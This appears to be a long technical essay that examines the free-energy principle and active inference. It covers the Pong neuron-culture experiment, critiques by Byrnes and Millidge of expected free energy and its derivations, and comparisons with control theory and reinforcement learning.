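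The team also tried to measure surprise inside the cultures, using the entropy of the neurons' firing as a stand-in. Entropy rose after random stimulation, as they had predicted, but it rose even more after silence. They point out that activity inside a culture need not mirror the unpredictability of its input. They call the results "interesting and supportive" but not conclusive, and say that future work should examine the cultures with a generative model. Nobody had specified one for the cultures, which is an important gap because surprise in Friston's sense is improbability under a generative model.

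Leventov thought the experiment was hard to explain without active inference because he saw no simpler level of explanation. Scientists can't predict the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons by simulating every cell, so they are unlikely to manage it for a culture of a million. A uniform culture also lacks the specialised regions that neuroscientists use to explain a brain. That left active inference, or a form of reinforcement learning that he considered equivalent at this scale.

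But the article itself suggests something in between, that regular stimulation after a hit might stabilise the connections that produced it, while irregular stimulation after a miss might break up the connections responsible. It presents this as a way neurons could minimise free energy, but a neuroscientist could propose and test the same mechanism without mentioning free energy. The article also cites a 2008 experiment in which Douglas Bakkum, Zenas Chao and Steve Potter had already used patterns of electrical stimulation to shape a cultured network's behaviour in a goal-directed task.

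### Byrnes's dilemma

When a reader asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind about active inference in the cortex if the Pong result held up, he said no. He sees the cortex as an elaborate learning machine whose layers, columns and connections evolution has arranged in particular ways. He says that studying loose neurons to understand the cortex is like taking a car apart, shaking the pieces in a dumpster and seeing whether they can drive. Someone could learn about nuts and bolts that way but not about engines. This is a reasonable limit on what a culture can show about the brain, but it also means that no result from a dish would have changed his mind.

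Byrnes's stronger argument is about what supporters mean by surprise. The Pong experiment is supposed to show that neurons reorganise themselves to avoid input they can't predict. If surprise means unpredictable input, the experiment supports the theory, but the dark room problem returns, because a dark room contains no such input. People also seek out unpredictable input. They enjoy stage magic and toys that behave in puzzling ways. Supporters usually reply that hunger in a dark room is surprising in a different sense, because the body expects to be fed. Byrnes says the Pong experiment doesn't support the theory if surprise has that meaning, because the experiment had nothing to do with bodily needs.

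*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* draws the distinction Byrnes relies on, between surprise in the intuitive sense of unpredictable input and surprise in the technical sense, and describes the two as fundamentally different. Kagan and colleagues trained their cultures with unpredictable input, which is surprise in the intuitive sense.

A defender could answer that the definition stays the same and only the model changes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that what minimising free energy involves depends on whether the agent has preferences. An agent without preferences only tries to fit its model to its surroundings, while an agent with them also tries to bring about what it prefers. A person has evolved preferences about food and warmth, but a layer of cells on a chip may have none that bear on Pong. Surprise could therefore mean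 only unpredictability for the cells, though it means more than that for the person.

This would make the two uses of the word consistent, but cultures with no relevant preferences should like a dark room. An experimenter could test this by letting a culture's own activity switch off all stimulation, with no ball coming back afterwards. If the defender is right, the cultures should learn to keep the stimulation off. If they don't, the defender would have to attribute preferences to them after all, and would need evidence of what those preferences are before using the Pong result to support the theory.

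### Other evidence from neurons

Some experiments on cultured neurons do specify a generative model. Kagan and colleagues cite work from 2015 and 2018 in which Takuya Isomura and his collaborators found that cultures can separate mixed signals. In "Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks" (2023), Isomura, Friston and two colleagues stimulated rat cortical neurons with patterns that mixed two hidden sources, and the neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other. They expressed the network's activity as inference under a particular model, and used the model to predict how the network's responses and connections would change. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the inference, as expected if the drugs altered the model's prior beliefs about the sources.

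This is better evidence than the Pong experiment in one respect, because the predictions were quantitative and could have failed. The result supports the idea that networks of neurons can carry out something like variational inference, a hypothesis Byrnes is happy to let neuroscientists pursue. But the neurons couldn't influence their input, so the result doesn't test whether living things act to avoid surprise. The evidence for predictive coding doesn't test this either, because it concerns how the cortex processes what it senses.

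Looking back on his doctoral research, Beren Millidge says the evidence that active inference explains what neurons and animals do is interesting but "quite weak". He says his understanding of the field dates from 2020 and 2021, so this judgement may not account for later experiments. He still thinks it is useful to ask what a brain would compute if it reasoned as Bayes' rule requires. But he now expects most progress to come from studying the brain's algorithms on their own terms before asking in what sense they are Bayesian.

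## Does expected free energy follow from the principle, and does it explain exploration?

When Millidge began his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, he hoped active inference would repair some weaknesses of reinforcement learning. He was drawn partly by its account of curiosity. Engineers who want a reinforcement-learning agent to explore often add a bonus to its reward, which they design by intuition. Supporters of active inference said their agents needed no such bonus, because expected free energy, the score they give to plans, already rewards learning and follows from first principles. Millidge looked for the derivation and could not find a sound one. He has since used some ideas from that search in his writing on AI alignment.

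Friston's account of why people turn on the light in a dark room depends on expected free energy. If expected free energy follows from the free-energy principle, then anything that persists and plans ahead has a reason to be curious. If it doesn't, active inference may still describe curious behaviour well, but the curiosity needs a separate explanation.

### Scoring a plan

The expected free energy of a plan is:

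**G = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]**

E is the average over the observations o and hidden states s that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. Q(s) is the agent's prediction about the hidden states before it sees the plan's outcome. P(o, s) is a biased version of the agent's generative model, in which the observations it wants have a high probability. The agent favours plans with a low G, and it scores a plan with several steps by adding up the G of each step.

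One can write P(o, s) as P(o) × P(s | o), where P(o) holds the prior preferences and P(s | o) is the probability of each hidden state given an observation. Active inference then replaces P(s | o) with Q(s | o), the belief that the agent would hold after making the observation. This is an approximation, which assumes that the agent's inference will be accurate. The score becomes:

**G ≈ −E[ln P(o)] − E[ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s)]**

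The first part is the expected surprise of the outcomes under the agent's preferences, and it is low when the plan leads to what the agent wants. The average after the second minus sign is the information gain, the expected KL divergence between the agent's beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before. The formula subtracts this gain, so the more the agent would learn from a plan, the lower the plan's score. If the agent's inference is inaccurate, G also includes a penalty for the error.

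### An irrelevant coin

To see what the formula rewards, suppose plan A leads to an outcome with a preference of 0.6 and teaches the agent nothing, while plan B leads to an outcome with a preference of 0.4 and also reveals how a fair coin landed. The coin has no bearing on anything the agent will ever do.

For A, the expected surprise is −ln 0.6, or 0.511 nats, and the information gain is zero, so G is 0.511. For B, the expected surprise is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. Seeing the coin takes the agent from even odds to certainty, which is an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693, so G is 0.223. The agent picks B, which has the lower G. Someone who maximised expected utility, with each outcome's utility equal to the logarithm of its preference, would pick A, because knowing how the coin landed wouldn't help with any later choice.

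Alexander raised the same worry when he asked why almost nobody wants to know the middle letter of the Bible. If all 26 letters are equally likely, finding out gives ln 26, or about 3.3, nats of information. Finding out whether a relationship with a particular person would last gives at most 0.693 nats, because there are only two possible answers. If curiosity were proportional to information gain, people would be nearly five times as curious about the letter as about the relationship.

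Supporters can reply that an agent gains information only about the hidden states in its own model, and that most people's models don't include the middle letter of the Bible. But once somebody mentions the letter, people can think about it, and most still don't care. If the modeller leaves out whatever people find boring, then the modeller's choices, rather than expected free energy, explain what people are curious about. Expected utility doesn't fit people perfectly either, since some of them enjoy useless facts. A theory of curiosity has to explain why some useless facts appeal to people and others don't, and measuring how much information each fact provides doesn't explain this.

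The coin result also depends on how the modeller writes down the preferences. The figure of 0.223 comes from giving B's outcome a preference of 0.4 whichever way the coin lands. But "the outcome with heads" and "the outcome with tails" are different observations, and a modeller could split the 0.4 evenly between them, giving each a preference of 0.2 and a surprise of 1.609. Subtracting the information gain then leaves 0.916, so the agent picks A.

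Even if this division is the right way to represent not caring about a coin, as a defender might say, it would also cancel the reward for reading a signpost, because the agent has no preference about what is written on the signpost either. If the modeller instead starts from utilities and applies Christiano's formula to each complete observation, heads and tails both get the full weight, and the agent goes back to choosing B.

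The agent's choice also depends on how strong its preferences are. The two outcomes differ by 0.405 in log preference, which is less than the 0.693 that the coin is worth. Doubling every log preference raises the difference to 0.811, and the agent switches to A. Since utilities have no natural scale, somebody has to choose one. That choice has much the same effect as choosing the size of an exploration bonus, so expected free energy doesn't determine how much an agent should explore.

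### Where the information gain comes from

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the claim that an agent obeying the free-energy principle minimises free energy in everything it does, including choosing plans. It must therefore expect to choose plans that will minimise its future free energy, or it would not be an agent that obeys the principle. Because it doesn't yet know its future observations, it has to average free energy over the ones it predicts.

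Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept this reasoning for the sake of argument and ask what the free energy of a future observation would be. Variational free energy compares the generative model with the beliefs an agent holds after an observation. The natural extension to the future keeps those beliefs and averages over the observations. They call the result the free energy of the future:

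**FEF = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P(o, s)]**

The free energy of the future differs from expected free energy, G, only in having Q(s | o) where G has Q(s). Subtracting the information gain, E[ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s)], from the free energy of the future cancels the Q(s | o) terms and leaves G. The agent is curious because G is defined using the beliefs it holds before the observation, and nothing in the argument about minimising free energy requires that.

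The substitution also spoils the relationship with surprise. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and so is the free energy of the future, with surprise now measured against the agent's preferences. Expected free energy is normally below the expected surprise, because it subtracts something that can't be negative, and an agent can lower it without lowering the surprise at all. By choosing B over A in the coin example, the agent cuts its expected free energy from 0.511 to 0.223 while its expected surprise rises from 0.511 to 0.916. (G can still be an upper bound if the agent's inference is so poor that the penalty for error exceeds the information gain. Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, since agents try to make the error small and the gain large.)

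They go further and say that the free energy of the future "actively discourages" exploration, which overstates the case. This quantity can be split into inaccuracy plus complexity, and the complexity is the information gain with a plus sign, so learning appears to increase the free energy that the agent minimises. But the two parts don't vary independently, and higher complexity is offset by lower inaccuracy. For plan B, complexity is 0.693 and inaccuracy is 0.223, which add up to 0.916, the surprise of an outcome with a preference of 0.4. An appendix to the paper shows that with exact inference the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise. Such an agent is therefore indifferent to learning, as someone maximising expected utility would be to the coin.

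The same paper reviews attempts to derive expected free energy as a bound on surprise. One natural derivation produces the right expression but averages it as if observations and hidden states were independent. The average would be correct if they were, but then observations would reveal nothing about the hidden states. Another proof, from Thomas Parr's doctoral thesis, works only if observations don't change the agent's beliefs. In the coin example, the agent would look at the coin and still think heads and tails equally likely. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, so these proofs leave out the part of the formula that people wanted to explain.

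Millidge and his co-authors limit their conclusion to models with discrete time steps, and allow that a justification might exist in the continuous-time physics where the principle began. They don't object to using expected free energy, and they accept that exploring may set an agent back now but benefit it later. But they point out that engineers defend hand-made exploration bonuses with the same argument.

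### Deriving curiosity from matching

Having taken the usual justification away, they propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future. The agent predicts what will happen under a plan with an unbiased model, describes what it wants with a biased one, and chooses the plan that minimises the KL divergence between the two:

**FEEF = KL(Q(o, s) || P(o, s))**

This objective rewards information gain as much as expected free energy does. It also keeps the agent's forecasts separate from its wishes, as Byrnes thinks the brain must. Once an observation arrives, the formula reduces to variational free energy, so one objective covers both perception and planning.

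It differs from expected free energy in how it treats noise. Consider a plan C, which leads to the same outcome as B but, instead of revealing a coin, shows the agent one of two random patterns of static on a television. The static tells the agent nothing about the world. With the preferences undivided and the inference exact, the scores are:

| Plan | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
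|---|---|---|---|
| A: preference 0.6, teaches nothing | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| B: preference 0.4, reveals the coin | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| C: preference 0.4, shows static | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.223 |

An agent using the new objective values static as much as learning about the coin. Millidge and colleagues describe the extra term responsible as another drive to explore, since it leads the agent towards situations where its observations are less predictable under its model. That may be useful if the model is wrong and the agent can improve it, but the agent wastes its time if the uncertainty is pure noise.

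Their follow-up, *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, explains why. A divergence objective rewards an agent for keeping its observations varied, and Millidge and colleagues trace the information gain to the following identity:

**entropy of observations = information gain + ambiguity**

Ambiguity here means how unpredictable the observations would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. The coin and the static both have an entropy of 0.693, which is all information gain for the coin and all ambiguity for the static. An agent that wants variety will take either, so its curiosity and its attraction to static are both by-products of wanting variety.

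Expected free energy equals the divergence between predicted and preferred observations plus the ambiguity, so it penalises observing random static but still rewards learning. It is arguably the better guide to exploration. The alternative objective has a clearer derivation, but that derivation doesn't start from the free-energy principle either. It starts from the premise that an agent should make its predicted future match a desired distribution, which someone who simply wants the best available outcome has no reason to accept. The 2020 paper says one could argue that the principle requires the alternative objective, but it leaves open which objective, if any, the principle requires.

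The follow-up also cites evidence that people explore in a directed way. For example, people look at the parts of a scene they expect to be informative. An agent that explored at random would take far too long in a complicated world. This counts against theories in which exploration is only random, but it doesn't favour expected free energy over a hand-made bonus for information, because both predict that people will look where there is something to learn.

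### One model for inference and planning

Parr and Friston had already proposed a different objective, generalised free energy, in 2019. It treats future observations as one more thing the agent is uncertain about, and applies a single formula to the present and the future. As Millidge and colleagues describe it, the agent has one generative model, its ordinary beliefs multiplied by a factor for its preferences, and holds separate beliefs about future observations and future states.

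This removes the awkward switch between one formula for perceiving and another for planning. But the information gain comes from a mismatch within the formula. The averages use the joint distribution, in which observations depend on states, while the two are independent in the beliefs inside the logarithm. For an agent with accurate predictions, the remaining terms again add up to expected free energy, so plan B still scores 0.223. Ordinary variational free energy uses the same distribution in both places, so a critic could ask why the future should be treated differently, as Millidge and his co-authors asked about G.

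### Da Costa's derivation from physics

The most ambitious reply starts from physics. Friston and colleagues had already called expected free energy a "fairly universal objective function" for selecting an agent's most likely path, in "The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple". Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offer a short proof in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They assume that the agent and its environment change together according to some random process, and that the possible histories are countable. They also assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a detailed enough description of the environment's history fixes everything the agent senses and does. They think this last assumption holds for anything large enough to obey classical mechanics, including people.

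They prove from these assumptions that the negative log probability of an agent's next actions equals an expected free energy, so less probable actions have a higher expected free energy. The proof is valid, but the result depends on interpreting the agent's preferences as the probability of each possible future given its history so far, and not its next actions.

Suppose someone drinks tea on 90 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest. Under this interpretation, their preferred future is a morning with a 90 per cent chance of tea. If they choose coffee, coffee is certain in the predicted future, and the divergence from the preferred future is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. The theorem then gives the probability of choosing coffee as exp(−2.303), or 0.1, which is correct but is the number the calculation started with. The theorem would also hold for someone who hated coffee and drank it one morning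 in ten to please a relative.

The derivation doesn't produce curiosity either. Da Costa and colleagues divide expected free energy into risk, which is how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones, and ambiguity, which is how unpredictable observations remain once the states are known. They say that minimising ambiguity leads an agent to seek clear observations, like a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because they can see there. But if the agent is precise, the environment's history fixes what the agent observes, so ambiguity is zero for every action and only risk is left. Ambiguity can matter only in the simplified models that researchers build for simulations, where observations may be noisy and the modeller chooses the preferences, and the proof doesn't cover the agents in those models.

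### Is a reward for learning needed?

Da Costa and his co-authors illustrate the benefits of their approach with a T-shaped maze. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each step the agent spends there, and the other costs $1,000. A cue at the bottom shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. According to the paper, an active inference agent goes to the cue and then collects a guaranteed $1,000, as most people would. An agent that maximises expected reward has no preference about where to go first, because every location pays zero on average, so it may waste a move by staying put.

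That is true only of an agent that looks one move ahead. Over two moves, staying in the middle and then guessing earns nothing on average, while going to the cue and then to the correct arm earns $1,000. Trying an arm at random also averages $1,000, because the agent earns $2,000 if the arm is correct and can switch and break even if it is wrong. An agent that adds up the rewards of both moves will therefore always leave the middle, even though learning itself earns no reward. It values the information because it can use it to earn more, and would ignore a coin that had no bearing on its rewards.

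Such an agent has no reason to prefer the cue to the gamble, but most people prefer the cue. Ordinary dislike of risk explains their preference, and a utility function can represent it. The paper acknowledges that small changes to the rewards, such as counting the loss as $1,001, would produce the same behaviour. It objects that the size of these changes is arbitrary and that adjusting rewards by hand is impractical in complicated environments. The objection is fair, but active inference has a similar problem because someone has to set the scale of the preferences.

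It isn't clear that ambiguity would send the agent to the cue anyway. The paper says that staying in the middle is more ambiguous than going to the cue. But as it describes the maze, an agent in the middle observes only its own location, which is perfectly predictable, so the ambiguity there is zero too. Ambiguity can be zero even when the agent learns nothing. Information gain does favour the cue, so the two halves of the formula that people describe as exploratory can rank places to look differently.

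The maze also helps explain why active inference seemed to need a reward for learning. Its standard calculations split the future into time steps and score each one independently. This hides the usual reason for learning something, which is that it helps later. Millidge and his co-authors wrote that deriving the best way to explore would probably require a model of connected time steps and of how the agent learns, which they left for future work.

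### Which formula is the original?

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, count four ways that papers on active inference write expected free energy: information gain with preferences over observations, risk over observations plus ambiguity, risk over states plus ambiguity, and the entropy of future states combined with an "expected energy". *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* had treated the versions based on states and on observations as equivalent. Champion and his colleagues tried to find a single definition from which all four follow.

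They note that the literature uses P(o) for both the agent's preferences and the probability its model gives to an observation, which can hide errors. A derivation may apply Bayes' rule to factors from different distributions, where the rule doesn't hold. To prevent this, they define a forecast distribution for what the agent predicts and a target distribution for what it wants.

Defining expected free energy as risk over observations plus ambiguity only partly recovers the other three formulations. The one with information gain is exactly equal to this definition. The two based on states are upper bounds on it, so a plan that minimizes one of them may not minimize expected free energy as defined.

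This approach also restricts what an agent can want. Suppose there are two hidden states, a sensor identifies the correct one 60 per cent of the time, and an agent wants the sensor to show the first reading 80 per cent of the time. Even if the agent is always in the first state, it will see that reading only 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the preferred states therefore gives them "probabilities" of 2 and −1. With this sensor, the agent's preferred probability for the first reading must be from 0.4 to 0.6.

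Champion and colleagues report that nobody has proposed a justification for this starting point. A second approach has a known justification, but it yields only the two versions based on states, and neither is the formula containing information gain that supporters use to explain curiosity. The justified versions still include ambiguity, so they may lead an agent to seek clear observations, but they don't reward it for looking at a coin or a signpost merely because it doesn't yet know what it will see. Four years after *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, researchers who build active inference agents had reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

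### Putting curiosity into the prior

Other papers build expected free energy into the model. According to *From pixels to planning* (2024), planning emerges when the modeller places priors over the paths an agent can control, so that the agent expects to follow paths with low expected free energy. The agent then chooses a plan by inference. But the prior already contains the formula for expected free energy, so the inference can't be a reason to believe the formula.

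de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, make a stronger claim. They prove that an agent can plan with expected free energy by minimising an ordinary-looking variational free energy, provided that its generative model includes a prior for its preferences and three "epistemic priors". One of the three makes a plan more probable the more uncertain its future states are. Another makes a state less probable the less predictable its observations are. The last favours observations that would teach the agent about the parameters of its model.

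Each epistemic prior is the exponential of an entropy or a divergence. Free energy contains the logarithm of the model, which undoes these exponentials and leaves the entropies and divergences as separate terms. Together with the preferences, they add up to expected free energy. The theorem is correct, but the same method would work for any goal. For example, multiplying the model by a suitable exponential would make an agent that minimises free energy prefer plans that begin on a Tuesday.

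These priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the inference is supposed to produce, so as the agent revises its beliefs about a plan, its prior for the plan changes too. Calling the result variational inference is a matter of definition and doesn't show that the free-energy principle would lead an agent to have such priors.

de Vries and colleagues do have a practical reason for the reformulation. Other methods search through a tree of possible plans, which grows very quickly as the agent looks further ahead, and the program needs separate instructions for the search. If planning is inference, one procedure can handle perception and planning, and engineers can interrupt it at any time and still get a usable answer. An earlier method from the same research group had subtracted an information term from the free energy, but only for the parts of the model that represent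 the future. The authors of the new paper thought it inelegant to switch formulas in this way. They moved the extra terms from the formula into the model, which may well make the software simpler, though the terms still have no other source.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) published experiments with this approach in a paper of the same title. They found that the epistemic priors do make agents seek information. When the results of actions were partly random, agents that inferred a policy, which can respond to events as they happen, outperformed agents that chose a fixed plan. The method also ran in environments too large for active inference programs that store their models as tables. Like the 2025 theorem, these results concern what an agent does once it has the priors.

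### Millidge's verdict

In a 2024 look back at his doctorate, Millidge described his results about active inference as mostly negative. He had concluded that expected free energy does not follow from a standard Bayesian treatment of choosing actions, and that the derivations he knew of were either wrong or assumed most of what they were meant to prove. His own explanation was that information gain comes from trying to match a distribution. He found this mathematically satisfying, but didn't think it gave engineers any particular advantage over adding an exploration bonus wherever an agent needs one. Derivations published since his doctorate give him little reason to change his mind.

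Millidge doesn't regret the work. He still considers active inference a good language for modelling how agents behave in small, discrete environments, and is glad that it encourages research on methods of inference that most of machine learning ignores. He also thinks people who work on alignment give too little attention to the Bayesian view of action. In his view, many of the disasters they imagine come from an AI that is far too certain about its goal, and an AI that kept track of its uncertainty about what people want would be less likely to pursue a mistaken goal to an extreme.

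## Is active inference better than control theory and reinforcement learning?

Active inference could be a good tool for engineers and neuroscientists even if nobody can derive it from the free-energy principle, but Steven Byrnes doubts that it is. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he finds it harder to think with than control theory or reinforcement learning (RL), two older ways of describing systems that pursue goals.

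### The thermostat quiz

Byrnes starts with a mechanical thermostat. A metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when it passes a set point. Engineers call this a feedback control system, because it measures a quantity and acts to bring that quantity back towards a target. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" the temperature that it brings about.

Byrnes then asks what happens if the coil is a bit sticky, if two thermostats control the same heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, or if the heater can turn on only once an hour. He thinks these questions are easy for anyone who has feedback in mind. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and the room loses 2 degrees an hour with the heater off and gains 4 with it on.

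A sticky coil delays both switches. The heater might come on at 19 degrees and go off at 21, so the temperature swings further and the heater switches less often. With an AND gate, the heater runs only when both thermostats are switched on. If they hang side by side with settings of 18 and 20, the room stays near 18, whereas an OR gate would keep it near 20. If they hang in different rooms, the AND gate can leave one room cold because the other is already warm.

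With a limit of one start an hour and no stickiness, the heater goes off as soon as the room reaches 20 degrees and can't restart until the hour is up. The room settles into a cycle of 20 minutes of heating and 40 minutes of cooling, between about 18.7 and 20 degrees. A sticky coil would help. Going from 19 to 21 degrees and back takes an hour and a half, so the limit would never delay a start.

An active inference description of a thermostat needs a preferred distribution of temperatures, such as a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with standard deviation σ. At temperature T, surprise exceeds its minimum by (T − 20)²/2σ². For a room at 18 degrees, that is 2 nats if σ is 1 degree and 8 nats if σ is half a degree. But nothing in the thermostat corresponds to σ, since the coil trips at the same temperature for both values of σ.

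The extra number is more useful for a heater with variable output, where it can set how strongly the heater responds to an error. Researchers have derived a description of this kind for PID controllers, the standard industrial controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) cites the derivation.

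Answering the quiz requires further additions to the model. With a sticky coil, the heater at 20 degrees may be on or off, depending on whether the room is warming or cooling, so the model needs a hidden state that records the direction. For the gates, the modeller has to choose whether the combined system prefers 18 degrees or 20. With the hourly limit, the room averages about 19.3 degrees, and the modeller can describe the system as preferring 19.3 or as preferring 20 and failing to maintain it. In each case, the modeller has to work out what the device does before writing the model. Byrnes bets that even the people who derived such equations would answer his quiz by thinking about feedback, and he is probably right.

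His other evidence comes from an earlier job, where he designed a complicated controller with several interacting loops, some reacting to errors and others anticipating them. It worked in simulation as he had imagined. He says that knowing about active inference wouldn't have helped, and that none of the many engineers he worked with ever mentioned it. This is weaker evidence than the quiz, because people tend to use the tools they learned first.

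### "Unhelpful" but not "incorrect"

Although Roman Leventov values control theory and thinks AI safety researchers neglect it, he at first replied that it is fine for systems that engineers design but very incomplete for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Byrnes answered that he wasn't proposing control theory as a grand theory of the brain, but that people should think about the parts that really are feedback loops as feedback loops. For instance, fat cells release the hormone leptin, and the brain responds to low leptin by increasing appetite, which helps keep the body's fat stores steady.

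Byrnes then asked whether it would be unhelpful, or even incorrect, to call a thermostat and heater an active inference system. Leventov agreed that it would be unhelpful but denied that it would be incorrect, because active inference mathematically generalises simple feedback control. He also corrected Byrnes's wording, saying that the system has a preference for a distribution of temperatures rather than a prediction of a constant temperature.

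Leventov compared the two descriptions to groups and semigroups in algebra. A semigroup is a set with an operation, such as multiplication, that gives the same result however one brackets a long product. A group is a semigroup in which one can undo every operation. So every group is a semigroup, just as, on his account, every thermostat is an active inference agent.

The comparison is apt, but it also shows a drawback of generality. In a group, if a × b equals a × c, then b equals c, because one can undo the multiplication by a. This can fail in a semigroup. For example, the whole numbers under multiplication are a semigroup, and 0 × 3 equals 0 × 5. A mathematician who treated a group only as a semigroup would make no mistakes but would lose this shortcut and many others. Similarly, an engineer who treats a thermostat as an active inference agent makes no mistake but loses the shortcuts that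 a more specific theory provides.

### The lizard

Byrnes makes the same argument about RL with a cold-blooded lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. He stipulates that its brain runs an RL algorithm. One could also say, as with the thermostat, that the lizard "predicts" a constant temperature, but Byrnes thinks this description only adds confusion.

Leventov objected that imposing an RL algorithm on the lizard was no more justified than imposing active inference, and that scientists should find out which predicts its behaviour better. Byrnes replied that he wasn't imposing anything. In his example, someone who looked inside the brain would find every step of a textbook algorithm in the wiring, with one group of neurons calculating a KL divergence and another doubling a parameter when the divergence got too high. Leventov admitted that he had mentally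 skipped this part and accepted that the description of the mechanism was more precise, but he still valued active inference for its general vocabulary.

In June 2026 Byrnes revised the example to prevent the misunderstanding. The lizard's brain now runs PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that shifts an agent's behaviour in small steps towards actions that earned more reward than expected. The reward is minus the squared difference between the lizard's internal temperature and a set point. If the set point is 35 degrees, a lizard at 33 gets a reward of −4.

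The lizard's goal is easy to translate, because Christiano's formula turns its reward into a bell-shaped preference centred on 35 degrees without losing information. The algorithm is harder to translate, because PPO learns by trial and error and has no model of the lizard's surroundings. If someone moved the lizard's warm rock to the other end of the tank, an agent that plans with a model could work out a new route at once. The PPO lizard might keep returning to the old spot until enough poor rewards had changed its habits, unless it had already learned to head for the rock wherever it saw it. Anyone who took the active inference description as an account of how the lizard plans would wrongly expect it to work out the new route at once.

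The example is limited, however, because Byrnes guaranteed that RL would win by stipulating that the lizard uses it. He could have stipulated active inference instead. Nobody knows a real lizard's algorithm in advance, so Leventov's first reply, that scientists have to find out, is right.

### What a failed action doesn't reveal

Byrnes thinks perception and action need different learning rules, because a wrong prediction shows what to correct, while a failed action doesn't show which action would have been better. If a lizard walks left and gets a reward of −4, it doesn't learn whether walking right would have brought −1 or −9. In machine-learning terms, learning to predict is supervised learning and learning to act is reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts that one equation can cover both, but concludes that they need separate algorithms.

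Leventov, who wants to study the two parts together, adds that someone who predicts each part separately still has to combine the results, and is then using a unifying theory in their head. He thinks it would be more reliable to write the theory down so that others can test and simulate it. Byrnes does not object to describing the parts together. He said that if a system has seven connected components, people should describe all seven and how they interact.

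A learned model complicates Byrnes's argument because it can supply some of the missing feedback. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built an agent that simulates a plan in a neural-network model of its surroundings and calculates how a small change to each action would alter the plan's score. The agent can use this calculation to improve its actions, but how well this works depends on the model's accuracy, since the feedback comes from the model rather than the world.

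Their agent also fits its model to past observations first, then holds its beliefs about the world fixed while it chooses actions. They explain that it would otherwise favour plans that rely on luck to reach its goal. Such planning is a form of the wishful thinking that Byrnes worries about, and they prevent it much as he recommends.

### Where the reward enters

The formal relation between active inference and RL is clearest through control as inference. This method adds an imaginary observation, that the agent acted optimally, to an ordinary model of the world. The probability of this observation is exp(r), where r is the reward, scaled to be at most zero. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions it probably took, given that it acted optimally.

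Suppose the lizard can go to one of two spots, with rewards of −1 and −4, and starts out equally likely to choose either. The imaginary observation has a probability of 0.368 at the first spot and 0.018 at the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of choosing the better spot is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.018), or about 95 per cent. An agent that chooses this way maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its actions. Researchers call this maximum-entropy RL, and several successful algorithms use it.

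In *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge and colleagues trace the differences between the two frameworks to where each one encodes reward. Both infer actions by minimising a variational bound, but control as inference encodes reward in an additional, imaginary observation, while active inference encodes it in the model's prior over real observations.

This small difference changes the objective. Active inference gains a reward for information, the curiosity term that Millidge could not derive from first principles. Control as inference lacks this term, so its agents explore only by varying their actions at random. But it has a term that steers agents towards states with predictable observations, which the active inference objective lacks when written in the same way. If both methods choose policies rather than fixed sequences of actions, both also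 include a penalty for departing from the agent's usual actions.

To confirm that the location of the reward was responsible, the paper constructs a hybrid version of active inference that biases the likelihood instead of the prior. The likelihood is the part of the model that links hidden states to observations. With a suitable bias, the hybrid's objective is identical to that of control as inference in a world without hidden states. But the likelihood now has to represent preferences as well as link states to observations. The part of the lizard's model that should give the temperature it would feel on each rock gives how much it would like being there.

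### One-way and two-way translations

Leventov says active inference is more general than RL because it includes RL as a limiting case and the reverse isn't true. He bases this on a 2022 paper by Barp and colleagues. This limiting case covers the "precise" agents in Da Costa's derivation, for which ambiguity is zero and active inference becomes maximum-entropy RL. Leventov concludes that treating a lizard or a person as an RL agent doesn't contradict active inference.

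Jeff Beck told Byrnes that active inference agents and reinforcement learning agents can each be mapped onto the other by choosing a suitable reward function and method of inference, even when the agent can't observe the state of the world directly. This makes the two frameworks about equally expressive.

Leventov and Beck disagree mainly about what counts as a reward. Leventov is right if a reward can depend only on the state of the world. Looking at a coin doesn't change the coin, so such a reward can't encourage an agent to find out how it landed, whereas expected free energy does. Beck is right if the reward can depend on the agent's beliefs, because an engineer can then reward the agent with 0.693 (the information gained, in nats) for going from even odds to certainty.

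Friston, Parr and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same distinction in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025). Much of RL relies on the Bellman optimality principle, which concerns the value of states, whereas free energy depends on beliefs about states. They infer that RL is "by construction, suboptimal" by Bayesian standards, and give its need for large amounts of data and its failures to generalise as examples. They suggest that active inference may therefore learn more efficiently.

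The argument is incomplete because RL researchers have long handled hidden states by treating the agent's belief as the state and applying Bellman's principle to it. An agent that does this exactly will gather information whenever doing so increases its expected total reward, and no agent with the same beliefs can expect more reward. It is suboptimal only if information is also counted as good in itself. The failures that Friston and colleagues list are real, but they come from particular learning algorithms, and an active inference agent that has to learn its model from limited data may have them too.

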